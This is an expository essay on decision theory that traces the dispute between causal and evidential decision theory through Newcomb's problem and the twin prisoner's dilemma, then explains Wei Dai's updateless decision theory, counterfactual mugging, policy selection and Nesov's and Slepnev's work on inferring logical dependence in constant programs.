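# Acausal influence and the meaning of actions in updateless decision theory

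## What a decision theory counts as the consequences of an action

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual answer is that it should take the action with the best expected consequences, but this leaves open what counts as a consequence. Most everyday choices, such as flipping a switch to turn on a light, don't raise the question. But a choice can also bear on events that it does not physically affect. Someone may have predicted it, or another agent may be reaching the same conclusion by the same reasoning. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm, counts some of these events among the consequences of the choice. Acausal influence means making a difference to such events without physically causing them. The idea has its background in a long dispute between two older theories, causal decision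 theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), over puzzles in which an action is correlated with good fortune but does not cause it.

### Decision problems and the word "if"

A decision problem consists of the actions open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and the outcome each action would have in each state. The agent assigns each state a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

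The probabilities used to weight outcomes can depend on the action. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather do so without the work. Not studying therefore "dominates" studying, meaning it is better in every state, and she concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely either way. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Suppose also that passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

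In general, with the sum running over the possible states S, the expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) · U(A and S).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this notation, and most of the philosophical questions concern the word "if" inside the brackets. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a rational person considers what would happen if he performed each act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, leave the "if" uninterpreted in their general formula and treat the competing theories as different interpretations of it. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, takes the disagreement to be about what an agent may hold fixed while it compares its options.

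The meaning of an action is whatever a decision procedure takes to follow if the agent chooses it. Most authors speak instead of an action's consequences, what depends on it, or what the agent controls. I use "meaning" because it leaves open how an action is related to what follows from it. The other three expressions all suggest an answer in advance, since "consequences" sounds causal and "control" sounds even stronger.

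An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two standard readings differ. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. EDT uses the evidential reading, which rates an action by what one should expect on learning that the agent did it. On learning that she had picked up the $1, one would guess that she had a reason, perhaps that a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. CDT uses the causal reading, which rates an action by what it would physically bring about. On this reading, one leaves the surroundings as they are, supposes that she picks up the $1 instead of the $100, and concludes that she would be $99 poorer. In the exam case, studying is evidence of passing because it helps to cause it, so the two readings give the same answer.

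### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which they diverge, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and nothing the agent does now can change the box's contents.

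Let *a* be the accuracy of the predictor, the same for both choices, and let utility be proportional to money. An agent who follows EDT conditions on each action in turn:

One box: *a* × $1,000,000

Two boxes: (1 − *a*) × $1,001,000 + *a* × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − *a* × $1,000,000

The first amount is larger when 2,000,000*a* is greater than 1,001,000, or when *a* exceeds 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a more general condition. He allows the predictor to be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other and writes *r* for the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. EDT then favours one-boxing whenever the average of the two reliabilities exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. The threshold is low here because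 the smaller prize is only a thousandth of the larger. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

An agent who follows CDT does a different sum. The contents of the opaque box do not causally depend on the choice, so the agent uses a single probability *p* that the million is there:

One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Two boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

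Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, and the accuracy *a* has dropped out of the calculation altogether. (It may well affect what *p* is. It cannot affect the comparison.)

Each side has an argument that it finds obvious. One-boxers argue from the winnings, since with a good predictor, people who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the two-boxers' reply to the argument from winnings with an analogy to air travel. Business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying the more expensive ticket does not make anyone rich. Two-boxers say that one-boxers likewise owe their million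 to the options they were lucky enough to face.

The friend compares the two actions with the contents of the box held constant, which the evidential theorist declines to do. The appeal to winnings compares people who faced different boxes, which the causal theorist regards as the wrong comparison. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis traces the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on indicative conditionals (if I take one box, I will be a millionaire), whereas two-boxers, including Lewis, rely on counterfactuals about what they would get if they acted otherwise. Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2009 survey cited in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

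### How an intervention gives an action its consequences

"What the action would physically bring about" is still imprecise. The most widely used way to make it precise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a problem as a graph. The nodes are the problem's variables, and the arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. The probability of a whole course of events is the product of the probabilities these distributions assign.

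For Newcomb's problem, let D be the agent's disposition at the time of the prediction, A its action, B the contents of the opaque box and M the money it ends up with. The disposition influences both the action and, by way of the predictor, the contents. The action and the contents together fix the money. So

P(D, A, B, M) = P(D) · P(A | D) · P(B | D) · P(M | A, B).

To evaluate one-boxing, the CDT agent performs an *intervention*, written do(A = one box). It sets A to that value by fiat and deletes the factor P(A | D), which amounts to cutting every arrow into the action. It then works forward along the arrows out of A and recalculates whatever lies downstream:

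P(D, B, M | do(A = one box)) = P(D) · P(B | D) · P(M | one box, B).

The factors for the disposition and for the contents of the box are the same as before. Everything upstream of the action, and everything on a side branch like B, keeps the probability it had, so only the probabilities for the money change.

In this notation the two theories differ by a single symbol:

EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A and S)

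CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) · U(A and S)

If action A does not cause state S, then P(S | do(A)) equals P(S). Everitt and colleagues say that causal and evidential decision theory (EDT) disagree over whether an agent's own action should change its belief about a hidden state. The EDT agent keeps the arrow from its disposition D to its action A and reasons backwards along it, treating the action as evidence of the disposition, which is evidence of the prediction, which is evidence that the box is full.

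Causal theorists have a good reason for cutting the arrow. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does not affect the second. Someone who wanted a second head would be foolish to pay for the first one on that account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a good decision aims at a good outcome, whereas the evidential theorist may be settling for a sign of one. Causal decision theory also has a technical advantage. P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A), so it is undefined when the agent is certain that it will not do A. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent that began completely certain it would take both boxes could not evaluate the alternative, and would take both. The CDT agent's comparison does not depend on how likely it thought its own action was beforehand.

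Pearl's graphs are one of several formulations of CDT. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I took one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Brian Skyrms and Lewis instead built the causal facts into the description of the states. All of these formulations recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the prediction stays out of an action's meaning because it is causally independent of the action, not because of the choice of formalism.

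### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Predictors this good are rare, but Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem is much more common than it looks. The million only has to depend on some process that could be used to predict the choice and is causally independent of it. The process can take place before, during or after the choice, and nobody has to use it to make a forecast. The simplest such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the agent in a replica of its predicament to see what the replica does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position.

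That turns Newcomb's problem into the prisoner's dilemma, in which two separated people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Lewis's version, defecting means taking a thousand dollars, and each player gets a million if and only if the other does not defect.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

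The agent's own payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the prediction. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged the claim that the two problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013) defends that claim in *There are replicas and replicas*. The same arithmetic applies either way, and it doesn't require the players to be very similar. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. Someone 80% confident that his partner will choose as he does expects 4 years if he confesses and 2.4 if he stays silent. He should stay silent according to evidential decision theory, but confess according to causal decision theory, because confessing shortens his own sentence whatever his partner does.

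Now suppose the copy is exact. Both players follow the same deterministic procedure with the same information, and both know this. No signal passes between them. The CDT agent intervenes on its own action. The copy's choice is on another branch of the graph, so the probability *q* that the copy cooperates stays fixed. Cooperating is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more. So the agent defects, the copy defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000.

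But two of the four cells in the table are impossible, because the players run the same procedure on the same input and so must make the same choice. When *q* is one half, the CDT agent values cooperation at $500,000, although cooperating with an exact copy always pays $1,000,000. Defection pays an extra $1,000 only when one compares cells in the same column, and every such comparison includes an impossible cell.

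Causal theorists know this and are unmoved. Lewis held that it is rational to take the thousand however alike the two players are and however certain they may be of deciding alike, because each would get his million or not regardless. Howard Sobel took the same line about a flawless predictor: the one-boxer is certain of a million and still would have done better with both boxes. The position is consistent. It does require the agent to rank its options by a supposition, "I defect and my copy still cooperates", that it knows to be incoherent as a description of two runs of one procedure. (Whether determinism makes trouble for CDT more generally is a separate quarrel.)

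Others, such as Leslie (1991), have drawn the opposite lesson. Leslie imagined an exact double in the other half of the universe and wrote of "quasi-causing" what the double does. One could have a bird killed there just by throwing a stone in the right way here. He granted that this is not true causation but thought it just as good for getting things done.

An EDT agent cooperates with its copy because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too. But it would give the same weight to any equally strong correlation, whatever its cause, and its formula does not represent the fact that the two players are running the same procedure. If that fact is what matters, CDT leaves it out, and EDT includes it only along with everything else correlated with the choice. What besides its physical effects could count as a consequence of an action?

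## Updateless decision theory: choosing the output of an algorithm

One answer is that an action's consequences include everything that follows from the fact that a particular procedure gives a particular output. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) built a theory on this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, later named updateless decision theory (UDT). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, a string of bits containing all of its memories and sensory data, and its decision is the string Y that it returns. Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than some other string Z. Simply running S to find out what it returns would not help, because the question is what S should be.

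Dai came to this partly through the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent in such a world cannot create or remove a structure, so its choices seem to have nothing to affect. In the comments on his post, Dai asked what consequences could be in that case, other than logical ones. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes the question of what decisions are and which of their consequences should count. He also recalls there his earlier idea that the quantum wavefunction never changes and a decision only selects the branch in which one's consciousness continues.

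### Computational and logical consequences

Some programs call S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y, and one can trace how Y affects the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of Y.

Newcomb's problem makes a simple example. Suppose the predictor works by running the agent's own algorithm on a description of the problem. The whole situation is then a short program:

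1. Run S on the description. If the output is "one box", put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise leave it empty.
2. Run S on the description again. If the output is "one box", pay out the opaque box. Otherwise pay out both boxes.

S occurs twice with the same input, so the same output goes into both lines. "One box" produces $1,000,000 and "two boxes" produces $1,000. A causal decision theorist changes the output in the second line and holds the first fixed, but the two outputs can't differ in any run of this program. One of Dai's readers worried that an agent able to simulate its predictor would fall into paradox or endless regress. Dai replied that S doesn't have to simulate anything, because it can work out that the program calls it twice, once inside the predictor and once "for real", and which output is better.

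Now suppose the predictor instead runs S′, a subroutine that a different programmer wrote in a different way but that always gives the same output as S for the same input. The new program calls S only once, yet its first line still cannot give a different result from its second. Dai calls effects of this kind *logical consequences*. They include computational consequences as well as looser relationships. For example, S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. The choice of Y then determines less about what S′ does.

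The exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma is an example of a computational consequence, since both players run S. A player whose code is written differently but computes the same function is an example of a logical consequence. An agent can discover a computational consequence by following a program line by line, but to discover a logical one it needs a proof, or at least a good guess, that two pieces of code are related.

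### The world as a program

Dai brings in physical objects by regarding the physical universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, or more generally as a mathematical object that contains S. Such a program is called a world program. Ordinary physical effects are then computational consequences of S's output. For example, a world program containing a light switch calculates the state of the bulb from S's output a few steps later. The agent's preferences about the universe must likewise be translated into preferences about how the program runs, and Dai regards doing this faithfully as a major open problem.

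An agent usually does not know which program its universe corresponds to, so Dai gives S a list of them, P1, P2, P3 and so on. A program's execution history is the record of everything that happens when it runs. The utility function assigns a number to each combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a possible history of P1, E2 of P2, and so on. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, this reduces to the more familiar form of a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run. The general form also covers agents that care about combinations, such as one that wants an event to happen in at least one of the programs.

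McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the definition in full. To specify a UDT agent one needs

- a set of possible inputs X and a set of possible outputs Y;
- for each program Pi, a set of execution histories it might produce, as far as the agent or its designers know;
- a utility function U, which assigns a real number to each combination E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩; and
- a function M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm were to return Y on input X.

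For any given X and Y, the probabilities M(X, Y, E) add up to 1. On receiving X, the algorithm calculates for every possible output

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all the combinations E. It then returns Y\*, the output with the highest total. Dai's own formula is the same except that he writes P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) for the probability. One reader asked him how the choice of Y could make any difference, given that Y does not appear among the things the sum runs over. It makes a difference because each candidate output has its own probability distribution.

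This has the same form as the general formula for expected utility, Σ P(S if A) · U(A and S), where S stood for a state of the world, but the supposition is different. In the causal and evidential theories, the supposition is that the agent performs an act, whereas in UDT it is that an algorithm returns a certain output on a certain input, wherever and however often that matters.

### What the mathematical intuition must supply

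All the difficulty is in M, which Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition". M has almost nothing to do in the Newcomb program above, but in general it has to find where S, or something logically related to S, occurs in each world program and judge how the rest of the run depends on those occurrences. No method does this reliably for every program, because Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. When a reader pointed this out, Dai agreed and concluded that an agent must use methods that are sometimes wrong, and so must be able to hold uncertain beliefs about mathematics.

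Vladimir Nesov added that S can matter in worlds where it never runs, because another agent there may be reasoning about it. His later work on "ambient control" concerns how an agent could infer such dependence.

Uncertain beliefs about mathematics fit poorly into ordinary probability theory, in which anything provable has probability 1 and anything refutable has probability 0. An agent that has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi may reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten, but nine of those ten possibilities are contradictory. UDT requires the agent to treat its own algorithm's output in a similar way. S is deterministic, so it returns only one output on input X, and M has to provide sensible probabilities for what would follow if S returned any of the others.

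Dai did not claim to know how to do this. He said in the discussion that the proposal had "huge gaps", and he described maximising expected utility as a placeholder until someone worked out the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty. McAllister also leaves M unspecified. His definition does not even require M to have access to the source code of the world programs, although he thinks Dai generally assumes that it does. UDT therefore currently specifies only the form of a decision procedure, and two agents that use it may choose differently in the same situation because their intuitions differ.

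According to Nate Soares, one of the developers of functional decision theory (FDT), Dai hopes to fill the gap with a method based on conditioning, as in EDT, using a probability distribution that covers logical as well as empirical facts. FDT instead uses causal-style graphs to work out what follows from an output that the algorithm does not in fact give. Soares's comparison is quoted on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted his proposal. The wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* also puts UDT on the evidential side in how it works out consequences. If so, UDT and EDT treat a supposed choice in much the same way, though they still differ in what they do with an observation.

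### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009) illustrates this with a case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a predictor known to be honest and reliable, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. The agent learns all this only after it has lost the toss and Omega is asking for the money. Paying will change nothing else, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

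Dai wrote the case as a world program. In his version the agent loses on heads, rather than on tails as in Nesov's. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program computes Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent values each final balance at its dollar amount and gives each run of the program a weight of one half. The figures below assume a perfect predictor.

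| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT recommends paying, by a margin of $4,950, which is also Nesov's figure for the value of paying. Yet by the time the agent chooses, it has seen the coin land heads. If it considers only the first column of figures, it compares $0 with $100.

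The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability *p* if S pays and with probability *q* if S refuses. Supplying these two numbers is a job for the mathematical intuition. Then

Pay: ½ × $0 + ½ × ($100 + *p* × $10,000) = $50 + *p* × $5,000

Refuse: ½ × $100 + ½ × ($100 + *q* × $10,000) = $100 + *q* × $5,000

Paying is better when *p* − *q* is greater than 0.01. A predictor that is equally accurate for payers and refusers meets this condition if it is right more than 50.5% of the time. If the prediction has no logical connection with S, *p* equals *q* and the agent should keep its money.

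CDT recommends refusing, since paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. EDT also recommends refusing, even though it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where the agent chooses before seeing what the predictor did. Here the agent has already conditioned on seeing heads, so tails has probability zero, and the correlation between its choice and Omega's prediction cannot raise the expected payoff of paying.

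The same goes for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed but not yet published in 2009. In that theory, the agent already chooses as if settling the output of an abstract computation. According to LessWrong's wiki, a timeless agent does what it would have committed itself to given everything it has observed so far, whereas a UDT agent does what it would have committed itself to without those observations. Yudkowsky said in the discussion of Dai's proposal that he did not know how to handle the mugging, because after the toss the probability of heads is no longer one half.

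### Why the agent never updates

A Bayesian agent updates by discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Dai's agent instead keeps the weights it started with, whatever input it receives, an idea Dai credits to Nesov. S still uses the input to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing. In the mugging, the weights of one half are part of the agent's utility function over the pair of runs, and seeing heads does not change them.

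An agent that ignored evidence would do badly in ordinary life, so UDT has to explain why updating usually works. Suppose that S receives X. Some world programs run differently depending on what S returns for X, and the rest do not. The rest contribute the same amount to expected utility whichever output S chooses, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison. A Bayesian agent keeps only the worlds in which it observes X. In most situations these are the same worlds that UDT keeps, because an agent's response to X makes a difference only where the agent receives X. The Bayesian also rescales the remaining probabilities, but multiplying every total by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so the two agents choose alike. They can choose differently when a world depends on S's response to X even though X never occurs there. One example is the tails run of the mugging,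 which depends on S's response through Omega's prediction.

Dai's second example illustrates the ordinary case. An urn contains five red and five white balls. A program draws them one at a time, and before each draw S receives the list of colours so far and must give a probability that the next ball is red. The score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour that came up, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and any other scores less. S cares about its average score over all 10! possible orders of the balls.

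Suppose S has seen one red ball. Its answer at that point affects only the orders that begin with red. If the next ball is red in *k* of these and white in *m*, the best answer *x* maximises *k* log *x* + *m* log(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *k*/(*k* + *m*). Four of the nine remaining balls are red, so *x* is 4/9, the same probability a Bayesian would give after updating. The same holds at every later draw. In the run that Dai prints, the forecasts go 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and so on, for a total score of about −7.98. Every order gives that total, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours and the probabilities for the ten draws multiply to 1/252. An agent that ignored its input and always answered one half would score −10.

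Economists also usually justify updating by its results. Dynamic consistency requires that an agent still want to follow its plan for a situation after learning that it is in that situation. Hanany and Klibanoff call this the primary justification for Bayesian updating. In the mugging, however, updating makes an agent dynamically inconsistent. An agent that heard about the game before the toss would plan to pay, and Nesov suggests it might even sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it later refused. After updating on heads, it no longer wants to follow the plan. A UDT agent pays without a contract, even though it had no chance to plan beforehand.

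Whether this is a good argument depends on why consistency over time matters. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that rationality requires it. He draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which a person at different times is not, in principle, a single decision-maker. On this view, an agent that has seen heads has no obligation to do what would have looked best before the toss. UDT's defenders can reply that agents who pay do better on average across the two ways the coin can land. That is true, but the person asked for the money knows how the coin landed, and the dispute is about whether the other outcome is relevant. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) takes its relevance as given by assuming that the decision logically affects both universes and that the two have equal weight. Paying follows immediately from those assumptions.

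The policy also depends on the starting weights. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second being, "No-mega", that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent had a chance *r* of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying would be worth (1 − *r*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing *r* × $10,000. Paying would then be better only if *r* were below about one third. A UDT agent cannot use the fact that it has met Omega to disregard No-mega, since that would be an update. In practice, it may be able to say that No-mega was always much less likely than Omega. But its starting weights must be reasonable. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that an agent that ignores too much of what it has learned could be permanently bound by an early mistake.

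Giving up updating also changes what the agent's probabilities mean. Yudkowsky imagined a coin toss in which tails puts one person in a red room, while heads creates an enormous number of copies in green rooms and one in a red room. Someone who wakes up in a red room might be nearly sure of tails, because he would almost certainly be seeing green if the coin had landed heads. A UDT agent that cares equally about each copy's winnings bets as if the chance of tails were still 50%, because its output for the input "red" determines one bet in each world and the two worlds have equal weight. Yudkowsky called this result "a huge bullet to bite", though he thought the argument for Dai's approach might be unavoidable.

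### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's original rule, now known as UDT1, chooses one output at a time. In 2010 he found a case in which that is not enough. Omega tells an agent that it has been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

The copy that receives "1" has to work out what its choice implies about the other copy's choice. Suppose that S returning A on "1" implies that S returns A on "2". By symmetry, B implies B, so the copies always match and get nothing. Suppose instead that A on "1" implies B on "2", and B on "1" implies A on "2". Then both options appear to be worth $10, so the copy is indifferent and might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they again get nothing. If each copy tossed a coin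 independently, they would do better but still match half the time.

The correction, UDT1.1, is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. In this case there are four.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Before using its input, the agent compares the policies and finds that the last two are tied for best. It needs a fixed rule for breaking the tie, such as taking the first tied policy in the list. With that rule, both copies choose the third policy because they have the same code. Each then applies it to its own number, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

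In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now takes a policy *f* in place of an input and an output. M(*f*, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm were to implement *f*. The expected utility of a policy is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E),

and on receiving X the agent returns *f*\*(X), where *f*\* is the best policy. The calculation of *f*\* does not involve X at all, so the absence of updating is plain from the formula. (Dai had come close to this in the urn example, where he suggested that S could generate random functions from histories to forecasts and keep the one with the best average score.) The cost is a much larger search. With ten possible inputs and two possible outputs, UDT1 compares two options each time it receives an input, while UDT1.1 has to compare 1,024 policies.

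UDT1 can solve the coordination problem if its mathematical intuition, M, is already certain that S returns A on "1" and B on "2". Each copy then calculates that doing its part pays $10 and that departing from it pays nothing. Such an agent satisfies the definition of UDT1, so one can object that UDT1 was never at fault. However, whoever built the agent had to solve the problem first and put the answer into M. UDT1.1 finds the answer by itself, provided that M can evaluate what would happen under each policy, including those the algorithm does not implement.

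## Inferring dependence instead of assuming it

UDT1.1 can find the best policy only if its mathematical intuition, M, can work out the consequences of each policy. Dai left open how M should do that. Nesov (2010) addressed part of this problem in *Controlling Constant Programs* by asking how an agent could discover for itself what depends on its choice.

An ordinary control problem comes with a formula that gives the outcome as a function of something the controller can set. For example, an engineer might know how a room's temperature depends on the position of a valve, and look for the best position. A world program comes with no such formula. It takes no input, so its code alone determines its output. Nesov calls this a constant program. In his model the agent is also a constant program, and he wanted to know in what sense one could control the other.

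### Three versions of Newcomb's problem

He compares three ways of writing Newcomb's problem as a program. Let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both. Let box(x) be what the predictor puts in the opaque box after predicting x, so that box(1) is $1,000,000 and box(2) is $0. Let extra(x) be what the agent gets from the transparent box, so that extra(1) is $0 and extra(2) is $1,000. The three programs are then

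world() = box(agent()) + extra(agent())

world2() = box(agent2()) + extra(agent())

world3(action) = box(agent2()) + extra(action)

Empty brackets mark a program without parameters. In world(), which Nesov took from another LessWrong contributor, Vladimir Slepnev, the predictor runs the agent's own program. We can find the right answer here by treating both appearances of agent() as a variable, trying 1 and then 2 in both, and keeping the better result. But if we replaced each "agent()" with the agent's full code, we would have a single long program in which no part is labelled as the choice.

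In world2(), the predictor runs agent2(), which returns the same output as agent() but may have different code, like Dai's S′ and S. An agent that searches world2() for its own name or code finds itself only once, in the term for the transparent box. If it varies only that term, it expects to control its own action but not the prediction. Taking the second box then seems to add $1,000 whatever the prediction is, so it takes both boxes and ends up with $1,000 in total.

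The third version looks more helpful, because it tells the agent exactly where its decision goes. Whatever the agent decides, someone passes it to world3() as the parameter. Here are the values of that function:

| | agent2() returns 1 | agent2() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **world3(1)** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **world3(2)** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each column, but as in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, only the top left and bottom right cells can occur. The problem is the same as in world2(), but the parameter can lead the agent to give more weight to the dependence it has been told about than to an equally important one it hasn't been told about. Nesov calls this *explicit dependence bias*. He recommends putting the agent's program back in place of the parameter, which gives world3(agent()), the same program as world2(), then forgetting where the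 parameter was and looking for every dependence from scratch.

The agent does not have to recognise its own code in the world program. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov imagined a case where the predictor runs agent1(), agent2() opens the boxes, and the agent knows its own code only as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three return the same output, it can decide exactly as before.

Causal decision theory starts from a description more like world3(). Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that Pearl's version needs a causal graph that already represents the agent's action. Someone has therefore decided which node is the action before the agent begins to reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds similar assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency. It calls agents "dualistic" if they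 exist outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways.

A LessWrong post from 2012, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, tries to reproduce the causal theorist's choice inside Nesov's framework. (ADT is "ambient decision theory", Nesov's name for his variant of UDT.) The post's CDT agent runs each function in the world program for a limited number of steps and treats the output of any unfinished function as an unknown. It can never finish running a copy of itself, because each copy would have to run another. In world2(), the prediction is therefore an unknown x, and the agent calculates box(x) + extra(action), as a causal theorist would, and takes both boxes. The UDT agent can also prove that two programs return the same output, so it replaces x with its own action and takes one box.

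The post originally suggested that running programs and comparing their source code would be enough to find all such equalities. A commenter countered that an agent too weak to run f() or g() should still see that f() + g() equals g() + f(), which requires a theorem prover that can use the fact that addition is commutative. The discussion also established that in world(), where both terms call the same function by the same name, even the CDT agent sees that it influences both terms, so it takes one box.

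This describes an agent that takes both boxes because it has failed to notice that agent2() equals agent(). Lewis recognized that a perfect replica would choose as he did and would still take the thousand, so a proof of that equality would not change his mind.

### Moral arguments

The code of world2() fixes its output, but the agent may not be able to work it out. The agent knows some logical facts and can infer others, up to a point. According to Nesov, statements about the agent's own decision, such as "agent() = 1", are unusual. The agent usually can't infer whether such a statement is true, but it can settle the matter either way by deciding. It can then infer facts that it couldn't infer before.

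Suppose the agent knows that agent2() always returns the same output as agent(). From the supposition that agent() = 1, it can infer that agent2() = 1 and then what world2() returns. It can do the same for agent() = 2, all before it decides, and combine the results:

[agent() = 1 ⇒ world2() = 1,000,000] and [agent() = 2 ⇒ world2() = 1,000]

Nesov calls a proved statement of this kind a *moral argument*. "Moral" here means only that proving the statement justifies the agent in taking an action, in this case taking one box. The agent learns the meaning of each action from such statements, so nobody has to list the consequences in advance.

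The arrow stands for the "if … then" of ordinary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. The agent returns only one output, so one of the two implications has a false first part. That implication is vacuously true, whatever sum of money follows the arrow. The implication for the chosen action has a true first part, so its second part must be true too. By choosing to return 1, the agent also settles that world2() returns $1,000,000.

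In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) turned this into an algorithm. His agent has its own source code and that of the world program. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, that a given output implies a given utility, then returns the output with the highest utility it found. Most of the theorems it proves have false premises, but the one it acts on has a true premise because the agent makes it true by acting. One reader asked what this added to the simpler method of replacing every call to agent() with a constant and seeing what the world program returns. Slepnev admitted that it added "not much", except that his agent would also notice a call to agent2() if it could prove that agent2() was equal to agent(). He mainly wanted to show that an agent with complete knowledge of its own code can still consider doing different things.

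The implications an agent relies on must be provable, and not just true. Another of Slepnev's readers imagined a world program that pays 1,000 for output 1 and 5 for output 2. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition is 99% confident of two statements, that output 1 leads to a payoff of 1 and that output 2 leads to a payoff of 5. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are now true, the one about output 1 vacuously so, and yet the agent has given up 995. Checking the statements against what happened would never expose the mistake. This is a serious difficulty for UDT, since it means that one cannot test M simply by scoring how much confidence it places in truths. (Requiring proof helps here, although valid proofs can also mislead an agent about the actions it doesn't take, which is the main trouble with proof-search algorithms.)

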